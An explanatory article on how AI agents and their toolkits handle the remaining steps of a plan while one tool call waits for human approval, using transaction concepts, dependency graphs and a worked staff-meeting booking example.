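# What an AI agent should do with the rest of its plan while one step awaits approval

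## One step waits for a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by choosing and calling tools, such as a search engine, a calendar, a payment service or a program that runs code. At each step, a language model reads the task and the results so far and proposes a tool call, which is a request to one tool with specific inputs, such as an email address and a message. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, and the model proposes the next call. The agent's plan is a series of these calls, though the model often chooses the later ones only after the earlier results arrive.

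Developers put an approval gate in front of calls whose consequences the people responsible do not want to leave to the agent. The gate blocks the call until a person approves it, which may take seconds, or hours or days if that person is asleep or away. What the agent should do with the rest of its plan in the meantime is a new question for AI systems, but database researchers had described much of the difficulty by 1981.

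### The approval gate

LangChain's *Human in the loop* documents how a toolkit for building agents handles approval. The software checks every proposed tool call against a policy. If the policy requires a review, the software pauses the run and saves its state so that it can resume later. The reviewer can approve the call as it stands, edit it before it runs, reject it with feedback or, if the "tool" is a question to the user, type an answer.

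*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company systems, specifies more exactly what to save: the tool's name, its inputs, the people or objects they refer to and a risk assessment. The system resumes from the same point with the same inputs if the call is approved, and gives the agent the approver's reasons if it is refused. Only that call has to wait, and the agent gets a reference number for the pending approval and can meanwhile work on other tasks, tell the user about the delay or plan alternatives.

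*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal agents, distinguishes an approval, which the agent needs when it lacks consent, from a clarifying question, which it asks when it lacks information. An approval can also provide information if the person edits the request. For example, a manager might approve a contract for 30 places when the agent had asked for 40, and later steps may need both the consent and the new number.

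Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them pause for approval during a run. Most of these ask about a single command or tool call. Others show the reviewer a proposed change to a file next to the old version, or ask for one decision on a whole plan before work begins. A few let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace, and ask only before it acts outside it. Depending on the system, the reviewer can answer yes or no, choose "always allow", or edit the action.

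Developers mostly decide which actions need approval by asking how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, a second allows harmless ones, and a person decides the rest. In OpenAI's *人間の介入(HITL)*, the Japanese edition of a guide for developers, the sample code always requires approval for canceling an order, but only under certain conditions for sending an email. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* lists payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to access rights as actions for a person to approve.

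Public bodies recommend human approval for similar actions. IMDA, the Singapore regulator for media and digital technology, wants organisations to define checkpoints for human approval at "high-stakes or irreversible actions". In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, it recommends approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. CyberScoop reported that, under the guidance, system designers rather than the agent should decide which actions need approval. Whether an agent may decide which other steps depend on the pending one is a separate and harder question.

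Irreversible calls are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These are a model's judgments about one company's traffic. But if every call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a plan of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^100). Real irreversible calls presumably cluster in certain kinds of work, so this is only a rough estimate, but an agent on a long task should expect to reach a step that needs approval.

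### How long the answer takes

A wait for approval matters little when the user is at the keyboard and the agent works in short bursts, but both conditions are becoming less common. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most action-by-action prompts in its coding agent with an automated check, by default on most plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97% of those prompts, many of them probably by reflex, but they rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval. The change therefore mostly removes questions people answered without thinking, and the remaining questions are more likely to need thought. People also leave agents unattended for longer. Anthropic reports that one customer, the robotics company Nuro, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning.

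The tasks have grown too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Since May 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, has warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test suite has too few harder tasks. It also notes that the hours measure difficulty, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people. The faster the agent, the larger the share of the total time it spends waiting for a given approval. An agent that works four times as fast as the expert needs four hours for a 16-hour task, so a reviewer who takes an afternoon to answer doubles the length of the job.

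Evidence on actual waits is thin, and most of it comes from programming. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Of those that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. The ones that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of those comments came from bots, so the second figure is an imperfect measure of human attention, but the gap suggests that an average would describe neither group. In *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, Choi and Joshi (2026) assume waits of minutes to hours and use 30 minutes as their reference, based partly on data about how fast people answer email. The waits in their experiments are synthetic.

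Software makers plan for a far wider range of waiting times. The sample program in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the user five minutes to approve an email and then skips it. Cloudflare gives "months or years" as the typical wait for one of its approval gates, and Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* says an agent can wait for days or indefinitely without using any computing power. These figures describe how long the software can wait and don't measure how long reviewers take.

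Approvals can take longer when several agents wait on the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several agents and checks on them now and then. The paper is about clarifying questions, but approvals queue in the same way. In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. The first answer therefore takes 1/*a* periods on average, and if *n* agents ask at the same moment, the last one waits an average of *n*/*a* periods. If a period is 15 minutes and the person is available in one out of four, the average wait is one hour for a single question and five hours for the last of five asked at once.

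### A staff meeting for 40 people

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to arrange a staff meeting for 40 people on a budget of 21,500 euros. The agent has finished two steps of its plan, and the third needs the finance manager's signature.

| Step | Action | Cost and terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect quotes | Free | Done |
| 2 | Place a hold on a venue | Free; lapses after 48 hours | Done |
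| 3 | Sign the venue contract | 18,000 euros | Awaits the finance manager |
| 4 | Book coaches to that venue | 900 euros; 20% cancellation fee | To do |
| 5 | Send invitations naming the venue | Free | To do |
| 6 | Draft the programme | Free | To do |
| 7 | Engage a speaker | 2,500 euros; refundable for 24 hours | To do |

Step 3 is waiting for the finance manager's approval. A hold is a provisional claim that lapses unless the customer confirms it in time, so the 48 hours are already running while the manager reviews the request. The three prices add up to 21,400 euros, which is 100 under budget, and cancelling the coaches would cost 180. If the agent books coaches and the manager then refuses the venue, replacing both at the same prices would bring the total to 21,580 euros, which is 80 over budget.

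### Commit, abort and undo

The vocabulary for such situations comes from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a group of actions that takes a system from one consistent state to another and takes effect either completely or not at all. In a bank transfer, the standard example, the bank subtracts 50 euros from one account and adds 50 to another. If it did only the first, the money would vanish.

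To commit a transaction is to make it final. Gray compares this to a wedding, where the minister pronounces the bride and groom married once both have said "I do", and the contract then binds them. To abort a transaction is to cancel it so that none of its effects remain, as when a shopper's card is declined and she leaves without the goods and without being charged.

An agent can go back in two ways, by rollback or by compensation. Rollback restores an earlier state by discarding changes that were never final, as when someone closes a document without saving. Compensation is a new action, taken after a commit, that counteracts the old one. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. The first payment stays in the records, just as accountants correct an error by adding an entry rather than erasing the old one.

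An effect is reversible if either of these methods can restore what was there before, or something close enough, and irreversible otherwise. Adding a calendar entry that nobody else has seen is reversible, but dispensing cash is not. Gray classes dispensing cash as a "real" action, along with moving airplane wings. Many effects fall between the two, and the staff meeting has several. The agent can delete a draft programme at no cost, but cancelling the coaches costs 180 euros. It can send a correction after the invitations, but 40 people will have read the first version and some may have bought train tickets. The coach booking and the invitations are external effects (changes outside the agent's own workspace), which the agent cannot simply roll back.

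Research on agents has begun to borrow this language. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) treats the approval as part of a transaction. The gate comes right before an irreversible action, such as merging code or publishing an article, and the component that performs the action first checks that a matching approval is on record. The paper explains that it uses "transaction" in a limited sense, because the design controls the moment of commitment but does not roll back whatever else the agent has done with its tools.

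### The same problem in databases

A database protects an unfinished transaction with locks. A lock keeps other transactions from changing a record, and often from reading it, until the transaction holding the lock commits or aborts. Without locks, a second transaction could read a provisional value and commit a result based on it. If the first transaction then aborted, that result would depend on a value that was never committed, and it would be too late to roll the second transaction back.

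Locks worked well at the banks and airlines of 1981, where a transaction lasted a second or two and even the largest firms had only about 100 active at once. Gray saw that locks would fail for longer tasks, and his example is close to the staff meeting. A travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer over several days, and the customer may cancel at the end. The customer sees all this as one transaction, but the hotel considers its booking complete as soon as it confirms it, so the travel agent can no longer abort the booking and has to cancel it with a further transaction.

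The travel agent also can't keep everything locked while the customer thinks, because other customers want the rooms. Locking also risks deadlock, where each party in a circle is waiting for another and none can proceed. Gray estimates that the frequency of deadlocks rises with the square of the number of simultaneous transactions and the fourth power of their size. Going from 100 open transactions to 10,000 would make deadlocks 10,000 times as frequent, even if the transactions stayed the same size.

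Gray's solution was to let only active transactions hold locks. A "sleeping" transaction, such as a travel arrangement that nobody is currently changing, would hold none. The drawback is that others can see unfinished work and build on it before anyone knows whether it will be undone. An agent waiting for a signature is like a sleeping transaction, except that it could never lock a hotel's or a coach company's records. The closest it can get is the free hold on the venue, which expires.

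### Three decisions, four answers

When the request goes to the finance manager, someone has to settle three things, whether the developer in advance or the agent on the spot:

1. What happens to the steps already done? The agent can keep the hold on the venue, try to extend it or let it go.
2. What happens to the steps that depend on the answer? A dependent step is one whose input, permission or point rests on the outcome of the pending step. The coaches and the invitations are plain cases, since both need to know the venue.
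3. What happens to the steps that seem not to depend on it? The programme and the speaker look safe. But the speaker comes on a particular date, which a different venue may not have free, and the fee comes out of the same budget that a dearer venue would use up.

Engineers and researchers have developed four broad approaches, which an agent can combine within one plan. It can stop everything and wait, using durable execution to preserve the paused program's state through crashes and restarts. It can continue with the steps that don't depend on the answer, here the programme and perhaps the speaker. It can carry on as if the manager had agreed and undo the work after a refusal, as in a saga, which splits a long task into short transactions that are each final once completed but have a compensating action ready. Or it can prepare everything without sending it, filling in the coach order and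 writing the invitations. This resembles two-phase commit, where all participants promise that they can finish before a coordinator tells any of them to do so.

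## Stop the whole run until the answer comes

The simplest policy is for the agent to send its request to the finance manager and take no further step in the plan until the answer arrives, whether that takes ten minutes or three days.

### The case for suspension

While the whole run is suspended, the agent can take no external action that depends on the pending answer, so a refusal leaves very little to clean up. If the manager refuses the venue contract, the agent lets the free hold lapse, and the company has paid nothing and told its staff nothing. An edited approval causes just as little trouble, because if the manager prefers another of the quoted venues, no coach company has the old address.

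Stopping the run also keeps the plan from changing while the reviewer judges it. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy assistant that has to answer whether a company can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. The assistant drafts an answer, rates the risk as high and stops. A reviewer sees the draft, the risk rating and the relevant policy passages, and the assistant finishes the answer only after it receives a decision and comments. If the assistant kept working during the review, the reviewer might approve a draft that it had since replaced.

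Finally, stopping the whole run means nobody has to work out which steps depend on which. The speaker for the staff meeting looked independent of the venue, but the date and the shared budget linked them. Such mistakes tend to surface only after a refusal, when someone has already acted on them. They are also hard to rule out in advance, because there may be no complete list of later steps to check.

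### The usual default

Six widely used toolkits all stop the agent's loop at an approval. In LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, the program saves its state and waits indefinitely, according to LangChain's *Interrupts*. The OpenAI Agents SDK pauses the run at the end of the turn, according to *人机协作*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide. In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a function written by the developer puts the question to the user and can stay pending indefinitely while execution waits. AgentScope, an open-source toolkit from Alibaba, "parks" the agent's reply. In Strands Agents, the loop ends and returns control to the user, according to its *Interrupts* page. A TanStack run can pause on several questions at once, according to *Multiple Interrupts*.

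In each case, the model gets no further turn in that run until someone answers, because a pending call has no result for it to work from. The toolkits differ in how they treat calls the model issued alongside the pending one.

### How a run sleeps for days

A program that simply sat in memory while a manager was away would waste resources, and a server restart would lose the agent's place. Durable execution avoids both problems by storing the run's progress outside the process that carries it out. A typical suspension goes like this:

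1. The software saves the conversation, the results of completed calls and the pending call with its exact inputs.
2. It sends the reviewer a request with an identifier, and the process ends.
3. When the reviewer answers, a new process, possibly on another machine, loads the saved state.
4. The software inserts the decision at the point where the run stopped. After an approval it executes the pending call, and after a refusal it gives the model the refusal as the call's result.
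5. The agent's normal loop continues.

In the OpenAI SDK, the developer can save the whole paused run as text in a database or a queue. OpenAI's guide *Guardrails and human review* stresses that the application should resume the same run from that state rather than start a new turn. Temporal delivers the decision as a "signal", a message to the waiting program. Its sample code accepts the signal only if the request identifier matches the pending request, so a late answer to an earlier request cannot approve a later one.

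The software can restore the run from a checkpoint or by replay. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the state that the new process loads directly. Pearson and colleagues warn that without one, a high-risk case in their policy assistant has no stored state to return to and can never finish. Replay rebuilds the state from a log. Prakash (2026) explains in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* that the runtime records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world, and later runs the program again from the start, skipping the completed steps. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* applies this to code written by a model. After an approval, the same code runs again, the completed calls return their logged results, and the approved call runs for the first time.

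Suppose the staff-meeting agent stops on Monday and the manager approves the contract on Tuesday. The new process starts the program from the top. When it reaches the request for quotes, the runtime supplies Monday's quotes from the log without contacting any venue. It then supplies the confirmation of the existing hold, so the agent doesn't place a second one. At the contract step, the runtime finds an approval but no logged result, so it sends the signature.

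Replay works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order each time. A model that receives the same prompt twice may propose different steps, so the log has to include the model's replies as well as the tools' results.

The Claude Agent SDK has a "defer" decision for waits that outlast the process. The developer registers a hook, which is code that runs before each tool call. If the hook returns "defer", the call doesn't run, the turn ends, and the application can shut the process down and ask the user through its own interface. When the application resumes the session, the same call triggers the hook again, and the hook returns "allow" or "deny" if the user has answered, or "defer" if not. Anthropic sets no time limit on deferral, but Claude Code, the coding agent underneath the SDK, deletes stored sessions after 30 days by default. If the hook waits for the user instead of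 deferring, Claude Code blocks the call after 600 seconds by default.

The software may change during a long pause. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with the paused run so that the matching version of the code can resume it. In Claude Code, the tool the agent wanted to use may no longer be connected. Before version 2.1.319, Claude Code dropped the pending call if the user sent a new prompt while the tool was disconnected. Now the call stays pending until the tool is connected again or the developer drops the call. Resuming a long session also costs money, because the model has to process the conversation again. In Anthropic's sample data, resuming a session after 90 minutes means resending 182,340 tokens (pieces of words), at an estimated cost of $1.14.

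### Why a step can run twice

When LangGraph resumes a paused step, which it calls a node, it starts from the beginning of the node rather than the line where it stopped. A node can contain several actions, so one that places the venue hold and then asks for approval will place the hold again when the manager answers. A developer on LangChain's forum, in the thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, objected to having to split such nodes in two to make the first half run only once.

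LangChain recommends that split, or putting the effect after the pause. If neither is possible, the action before the pause should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it leaves the result unchanged. Setting an order's status to "pending approval" is idempotent, but adding a line to a log is not, because each repetition adds another.

Runtimes that log each call have a narrower version of the same problem. If the process crashes after the venue accepts the signature but before the runtime logs the result, the replay finds no result and signs again.

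An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. The agent attaches the key, a unique identifier, to its request, and the receiving service stores it with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first outcome and does nothing else. The key has to be identical both times, so the software should build it from something it saved before the pause, such as the run number and call number. A key that contained the current time would change when the run resumed, so it would give no protection.

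The service must also keep the key for longer than the pause. If a payment provider deletes keys after 24 hours, a run that makes a payment on Monday and repeats it on Wednesday pays twice. Many services, including most venues that take bookings by email, don't support keys at all. For those, the agent has to check whether the first request went through before it sends another.

### Three calls in one turn

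When a model proposes several calls in one turn, "stop everything" means different things in different toolkits. Suppose the staff-meeting agent proposes in a single turn to sign the venue contract, engage the speaker, and save a draft programme, in that order. The company requires approval for the contract and the speaker but not for the draft. The manager can approve the speaker on Monday but needs until Wednesday to decide on the venue.

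| Toolkit | What happens to the three calls |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The agent saves the draft, and the manager sees both requests. The agent can engage the speaker on Monday while the contract stays pending. |
| Strands | The agent saves the draft if the calls run concurrently. The loop then stops and returns both requests. |
| AgentScope | The draft waits if it has not run when the pause begins. |
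| LangGraph, with all calls in one node | The run stops at the contract. The speaker and the draft wait, and the manager does not yet see the request for the speaker. |
| TanStack AI | The manager sees both requests, but the answer on the speaker has no effect until the manager has also decided on the contract. |
| Claude Agent SDK, using "defer" | Claude Code ignores "defer" because the turn contains several calls, and applies its normal permission checks. |

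The OpenAI SDK withholds only the calls that need approval. It also accepts partial answers, which can bring back the risk that suspending the run removes. The application can resume the run with one decision, and the run pauses again for the other. Once the manager approves the speaker, the agent can engage them on Monday for 2,500 euros, before the venue is decided. If the manager refuses the venue on Wednesday, the 24-hour refund period is over, and the company has a speaker for a particular date and possibly nowhere to hold the meeting. The manager may have approved the speaker on the assumption that the meeting would go ahead.

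TanStack AI prevents this by holding the answers until the set is complete, and its server checks the full set before accepting any of it. AG-UI, a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, similarly treats it as an error if an application resumes a run without addressing every open question. The manager can still approve the speaker and refuse the venue, but neither decision takes effect until both are made, so an easy decision has to wait for a hard one.

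In the LangGraph version, the agent can sign the venue contract twice. LangChain's sample code runs the calls in a loop inside one node, and each tool pauses for its own approval. When the manager approves the contract on Wednesday, the node restarts and the agent signs. The loop then reaches the speaker and pauses again. When the manager approves the speaker, the node restarts from the top, reuses the stored contract approval, and the agent signs the contract again. This follows from LangChain's documented rules for resuming a node, and a developer can avoid it by giving each call its own node or attaching an idempotency key to the signature. LangGraph can also run the two approvals as parallel branches, so that both requests reach the manager together and the software matches each answer to its request by identifier.

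The Claude Agent SDK's restriction on "defer" matters most for long waits. "Defer" works only when the agent runs without an interactive session and the pending call is the only one in its turn. If a turn has three calls, the application has to keep the process running while the manager decides. Otherwise, Claude Code denies the call because nobody is there to answer.

### From open connections to resumable requests

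Sometimes a tool, rather than the agent's own software, requires the approval. For example, a database tool may detect halfway through a call that the requested change would delete user records. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) recounts that before July 2026, the tool's server could send the user a question while the original call stayed active.

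Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, describes why stopping the whole run often failed in large installations. Servers commonly kept the half-finished call in memory and the connection open while waiting for the person's answer. The answer then had to reach the same server, even though large services spread their traffic over many servers. Network equipment closes connections that stay silent for too long, and a routine software update could shut down the server holding the call.

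The version of the protocol released on 28 July 2026 drops this arrangement. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a server that needs an answer now ends its response with the status "input_required" and lists its questions. The agent's software collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers attached. The server can also include a block of data recording its progress, which the agent's software must return unchanged. Any server that can verify the block can then finish the job.

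Because the block passes through the agent's software, someone could tamper with it. The *Multi Round-Trip Requests* part of the Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to protect the block, for example with a cryptographic signature, whenever it affects permissions or what the tool does. It also recommends a short expiry time. Neither measure stops someone from using a valid block twice, so a server that must act only once has to enforce that itself.

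The short expiry makes the mechanism a poor fit for slow reviewers. In Caldeira's demonstration, an agent tries to run a script that deletes old user records from a live database, and the signed block is valid for five minutes. An operator who confirms later than that gets a refusal, and the agent has to start the call again. Cloudflare likewise gives "minutes" as the typical wait for questions that come from MCP servers. If an approval may take days, the agent's own software can ask the reviewer before making the call and keep its own checkpoint while it waits.

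The new design also weakens one technical reason for stopping the agent. The first call and its retry are independent requests, and the specification allows for the agent's software sending other requests in parallel. The protocol therefore lets the agent do other work while it waits, and the developer decides whether it should.

### The staff meeting on hold

Suppose the agent suspends the whole staff-meeting plan and the finance manager answers after three days. By then, the 48-hour hold on the venue has lapsed. The agent resumes with permission to sign a contract for a room that the venue may have given to someone else, and whether that permission still applies is a separate problem. The agent also hasn't drafted the programme, which needed nothing from the manager.

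Prakash's example has the same weakness. An agent that orders parts for a factory waits two days for a manager to approve the price and three weeks for delivery. In that time the supplier may ask a question or raise the price, and a fully suspended agent would not respond. If it also holds something another agent needs, both can get stuck.

Stopping the whole run can also make separate waits add up. If the venue contract and the speaker both need approval, and each answer takes three days, an agent that waits for the first answer before asking about the speaker will wait six days in total. It would wait only three if it asked about both at once and the manager could consider them at the same time.

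Defenders of suspension have good replies to most of this. An agent may need only a few minutes to draft a programme, so postponing the draft adds only those minutes to a three-day wait. Working ahead can't save more time than the postponed work takes, which is often very little for a fast agent.

The lapsed hold is more serious, but the agent could not have signed the contract without the manager anyway. It needed an earlier answer or a longer hold. The request can state when the hold lapses, so that the manager knows the deadline. Before it suspends the run, the software can also set a timer, such as Temporal's, which survives crashes and restarts. Shortly before the 48 hours are up, the timer can trigger a reminder to the manager or a request to the venue for more time. Asking the venue is an exception to full suspension, but a small one that the developer can define in advance.

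Defenders can also reorder the plan. If the agent drafts the programme before it asks for the signature, and requests both approvals together, it can stop completely and still lose little. But then the developer or the agent has to judge whether the programme depends on the venue, and suspension was appealing partly because nobody had to make that judgement.

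## Continue the steps that do not depend on the answer

An agent can also use the wait to work on steps that the answer won't affect. It can draft a programme today, for example, whatever the finance manager decides about the venue contract. But someone has to work out which of the remaining steps might depend on the answer.

### The plan as a graph

A dependency graph shows which steps must wait for approval and which can continue. Each step is a node, and an arrow from one step to another means that the second can't run until the first has finished. The arrows must not form a loop. A step's descendants are all the steps reachable from it by following arrows. When a step needs approval, only that step and its descendants wait.

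Some agent software already schedules tool calls this way to save time. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) builds on LLMCompiler, a 2024 system that runs calls in parallel as soon as their inputs are ready. An approval can be treated as another input that is slow to arrive.

Continuing saves almost no time if the independent step is short, such as drafting a programme, but it saves more if that step also involves waiting for a reply. For example, a speaker may take two days to say whether she is free and what she charges. If the agent asks her on the first day, it has her answer before the manager's, and asking does not commit the company to anything.

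The procedure is short:

1. Mark the pending step as waiting for a person.
2. Follow the arrows out of it and block every step they lead to, directly or through other steps.
3. Run each remaining step once everything it needs has finished.
4. When the answer comes, recompute. After an approval, run the pending step and release the steps behind it. After an edit, do the same with the new values. After a refusal, cancel the blocked steps or attach them to a replacement for the refused one.

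Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, calls the steps that may run at a given moment the ready set. If *E* is the set of arrows and (*u*, *v*) is an arrow from step *u* to step *v*, then:

ready set = {*v* not yet started : every *u* with (*u*, *v*) in *E* has finished}

If a scheduler computes the ready set, it automatically blocks every step that depends on the pending one, directly or indirectly, because the pending step hasn't finished. Listing the blocked steps is still useful, because the reviewer can see what the delay is holding up and the agent can see what to reconsider after a refusal.

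Suppose the developer of the staff-meeting agent draws arrows only where one step plainly needs another. Arrows run from the quotes to the hold, from the hold to the contract, and from the contract to the coaches and the invitations. Another runs from the hold to the speaker, who needs a date. On Monday, the agent marks the contract as waiting and blocks the coaches and the invitations. The programme and the speaker are in the ready set, so the agent drafts the programme and engages the speaker.

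The manager answers on Thursday. If the answer is yes and the venue has extended its hold, the agent signs, and the coaches and invitations enter the ready set. If the answer is no, the agent adds a new step, a contract with another venue, and makes the coaches and invitations depend on it. The draft programme is still usable, but there is now a problem with the speaker.

### The speaker and the shared budget

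The speaker's booking doesn't need anything from the venue contract. But if the manager refuses the venue and the best alternative costs 19,500 euros, that would leave only 2,000 euros of the 21,500-euro budget, and the 24-hour refund period for the speaker ended on Tuesday.

| | Speaker booked on Monday | Speaker not booked |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative venue | 19,500 | 19,500 |
| Coaches | 900 | 900 |
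| Speaker | 2,500 | 0 |
| Total | 22,900 | 20,400 |
| Compared with the budget | 1,400 over | 1,100 left |

If the company has not booked a speaker, it can take the more expensive venue and look for a speaker who charges 1,100 euros or less. If it has already booked one, it has to exceed the budget, find a cheaper venue or write off 2,500 euros.

The agent could have treated the speaker as independent only if every venue the manager might choose cost 18,100 euros or less (21,500 − 900 − 2,500). More generally, the amount it can safely spend during the wait is the budget minus the money reserved for blocked steps and the most the pending step might cost. If the most expensive acceptable venue costs 19,500 euros, the agent can safely spend 1,100 euros.

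*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 106 runs in which an agent kept working while others reported back to it. One error was accepting plans that each passed their own checks but together exceeded the budget for the whole task.

### Kinds of dependency

A developer who wants to find such cases in advance has at least five kinds of dependency to look for.

| Kind | Why the step has to wait | Example |
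|---|---|---|
| Data | It uses a value that the pending step produces or the reviewer may change | The coaches need the address of the approved venue |
| Order | It has to come later, even if it uses no such value | Invitations should go out only after the company has a venue |
| Shared resource | Both steps draw on the same limited supply | The speaker and the venue share a budget and a date |
| Permission | The approval also authorises the later step | The company may release money for the meeting only once the manager has signed |
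| Purpose | A refusal would make it pointless | Nobody needs a programme if the manager cancels the meeting |

Even data dependencies can be hard to see. The agent already has the venue's address from the quote, so a program that only checked whether it could fill in every field of the coach order would place the order. But the order has to wait for the manager's answer, which determines whether that address is the right one.

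The order of two steps can matter even when no value passes between them. Wei gives the example of an agent that must change some code and then run tests. The command that starts the tests is the same before and after the change, but only a run after the change tests the new code. *GRADE* (2026), a method for drawing an agent's run as a graph, therefore records the order of steps separately from whether one step relies on another. Data lineage records, which trace where each piece of data came from, have no arrow between steps that exchanged nothing, so the speaker and the venue would look unrelated in them.

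An agent can easily treat an approval as covering more than it does. In *Beyond Object Validation*, Liu (2026) proposes that approval of one item or risk must not count as approval of another unless an explicit policy allows it. Under that rule, the manager's signature on the venue contract would not authorise the speaker's fee, even though both are for the same meeting.

Purpose is the only kind of dependence that does not always have to block a step. If the manager cancels the meeting, a draft programme will have cost the company almost nothing, but the speaker will have cost it 2,500 euros. An agent can reasonably go ahead with a step if a refusal would only waste it, and if it is cheap and affects nobody outside the company.

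### Designs that keep the agent working

Wei's own design, Graph Harness, follows the dependency graph most closely. A planner, which may be a language model, draws up the graph. The software checks it for circular dependencies and unreachable steps, then runs the steps in the ready set. A step that needs a person is marked "waiting_human", and steps held up by a dependency can be marked "blocked". The wait for a person has a time limit, and Wei relies on this limit to argue that every run eventually ends. The graph stays fixed while it is in use, so replacing a refused venue would require a new version of the plan. This makes it possible to trace each action to the plan it belonged to. Wei also wants stricter scheduling for writes, deletions and messages to outsiders than for actions that only read.

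The paper's main example is a bug fix with ten steps. An ordinary agent takes 11 turns, one after another, while Graph Harness needs six rounds because it can search two modules at once and update the documentation while making the repair. Wei calculated these figures theoretically. Graph Harness is a design proposal that nobody has yet tested in experiments.

The example also shows how easily a dependency can be left out. In Wei's graph, the documentation depends on the analysis of the bug but not on the patch, so an agent following the graph would update the documentation while the patch awaited approval. That is harmless if the new text explains the existing behaviour, but if it describes the repaired behaviour and the reviewer refuses the patch, the documentation will be wrong.

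The Agent-First Tool API runs in a working company system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. The system notifies the agent when the approver answers, so the agent can use the result the next time it plans (Pan and Hou, 2026, *Agent-First Tool APIs*). Until then, the agent can work on other tasks, but the design gives it no dependency graph for choosing them.

Pan and Hou compared their interface with a conventional one on 50 tasks, using the same model for both. The success rate rose from 64% to 88%, and the share of tasks that needed human intervention fell from 22% to 6%. Besides non-blocking approval, the new interface lets the agent describe a shop or a person instead of supplying an exact identifier, and it returns more helpful error messages. Errors from invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2, which probably explains much of the improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether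 non-blocking approval contributed.

New approvals can also turn up during a wait. Their system raises an action's risk by one level if it affects more than ten items, and by another if it is a batch of more than five. A low-risk action raised two levels becomes high risk and requires approval. If the staff-meeting agent used a low-risk messaging tool, it could send one email without approval, but the 40 invitations would need a reviewer. A graph with one pending step on Monday could therefore have two by Thursday.

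*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a security specification (Errico, 2026), requires the system to defer any action that depends on the output of a deferred action. Independent actions should proceed, and the system must cap the number of deferred actions. This rule covers only outputs. Booking the speaker uses no output of the venue contract, so a system that followed the wording exactly would let the agent make the booking while the contract awaits approval.

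Liu's rule is broader and covers packages of documents that an agent prepares for release, such as a score sheet, a certificate and a report. If one item is blocked, every official or published item derived from it is blocked too. The only exception is a declared cut, which is a change that removes the dependency. The system must then check the remaining items again before releasing them. Liu has not yet compared the full set of rules with existing checks.

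The invitations show why the second check matters. A message that gives the date but leaves out the venue still has to wait, because the date comes from the hold on this venue and another venue may not be free that day. The agent could ask the 40 people about their dietary needs now, since that message would include neither the date nor the venue. Booking the speaker can also pass the check if the agent sets aside 19,500 euros for the venue and finds someone for 1,100 euros or less on a flexible date.

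### How well agents track dependencies

All of this assumes that the plan correctly records which steps depend on which, and most agents don't record dependencies at all. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 let the model pick one action after another. In these, the model has to infer or remember dependencies from the text, and no software stops it from taking a step too early.

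Three benchmarks from 2026 give an idea of how well models do this. The agent doesn't wait for a person in any of them, but all three test skills it would need.

Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, tested whether models can keep a dependency graph correct. They assembled 10,626 cases in which an agent was partway through a plan when something went wrong, such as a missing dependency or a failed tool call. The model had to explain the problem and write an updated graph. On the easier cases, the best model scored 74.3 out of 100 for the structure of its graph, and GPT-5.2 scored 57.5. Only one of the five checks combined in that score is about dependencies, so it doesn't give the share of dependencies the models got right. DeepSeek-V4-flash, one of the stronger models, scored 84.3 for diagnosing wrong inputs to a tool but only 72.6 for diagnosing wrong dependencies.

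GPT-5.2 completed 92.6% of the tasks despite its weak graphs. Guan and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the goal through redundant calls and repeated attempts. Retrying has little consequence in their simulated environment, but an agent that books a speaker too early has already spent the money. The structural score is therefore probably the better guide to how an agent would behave while a step awaits approval.

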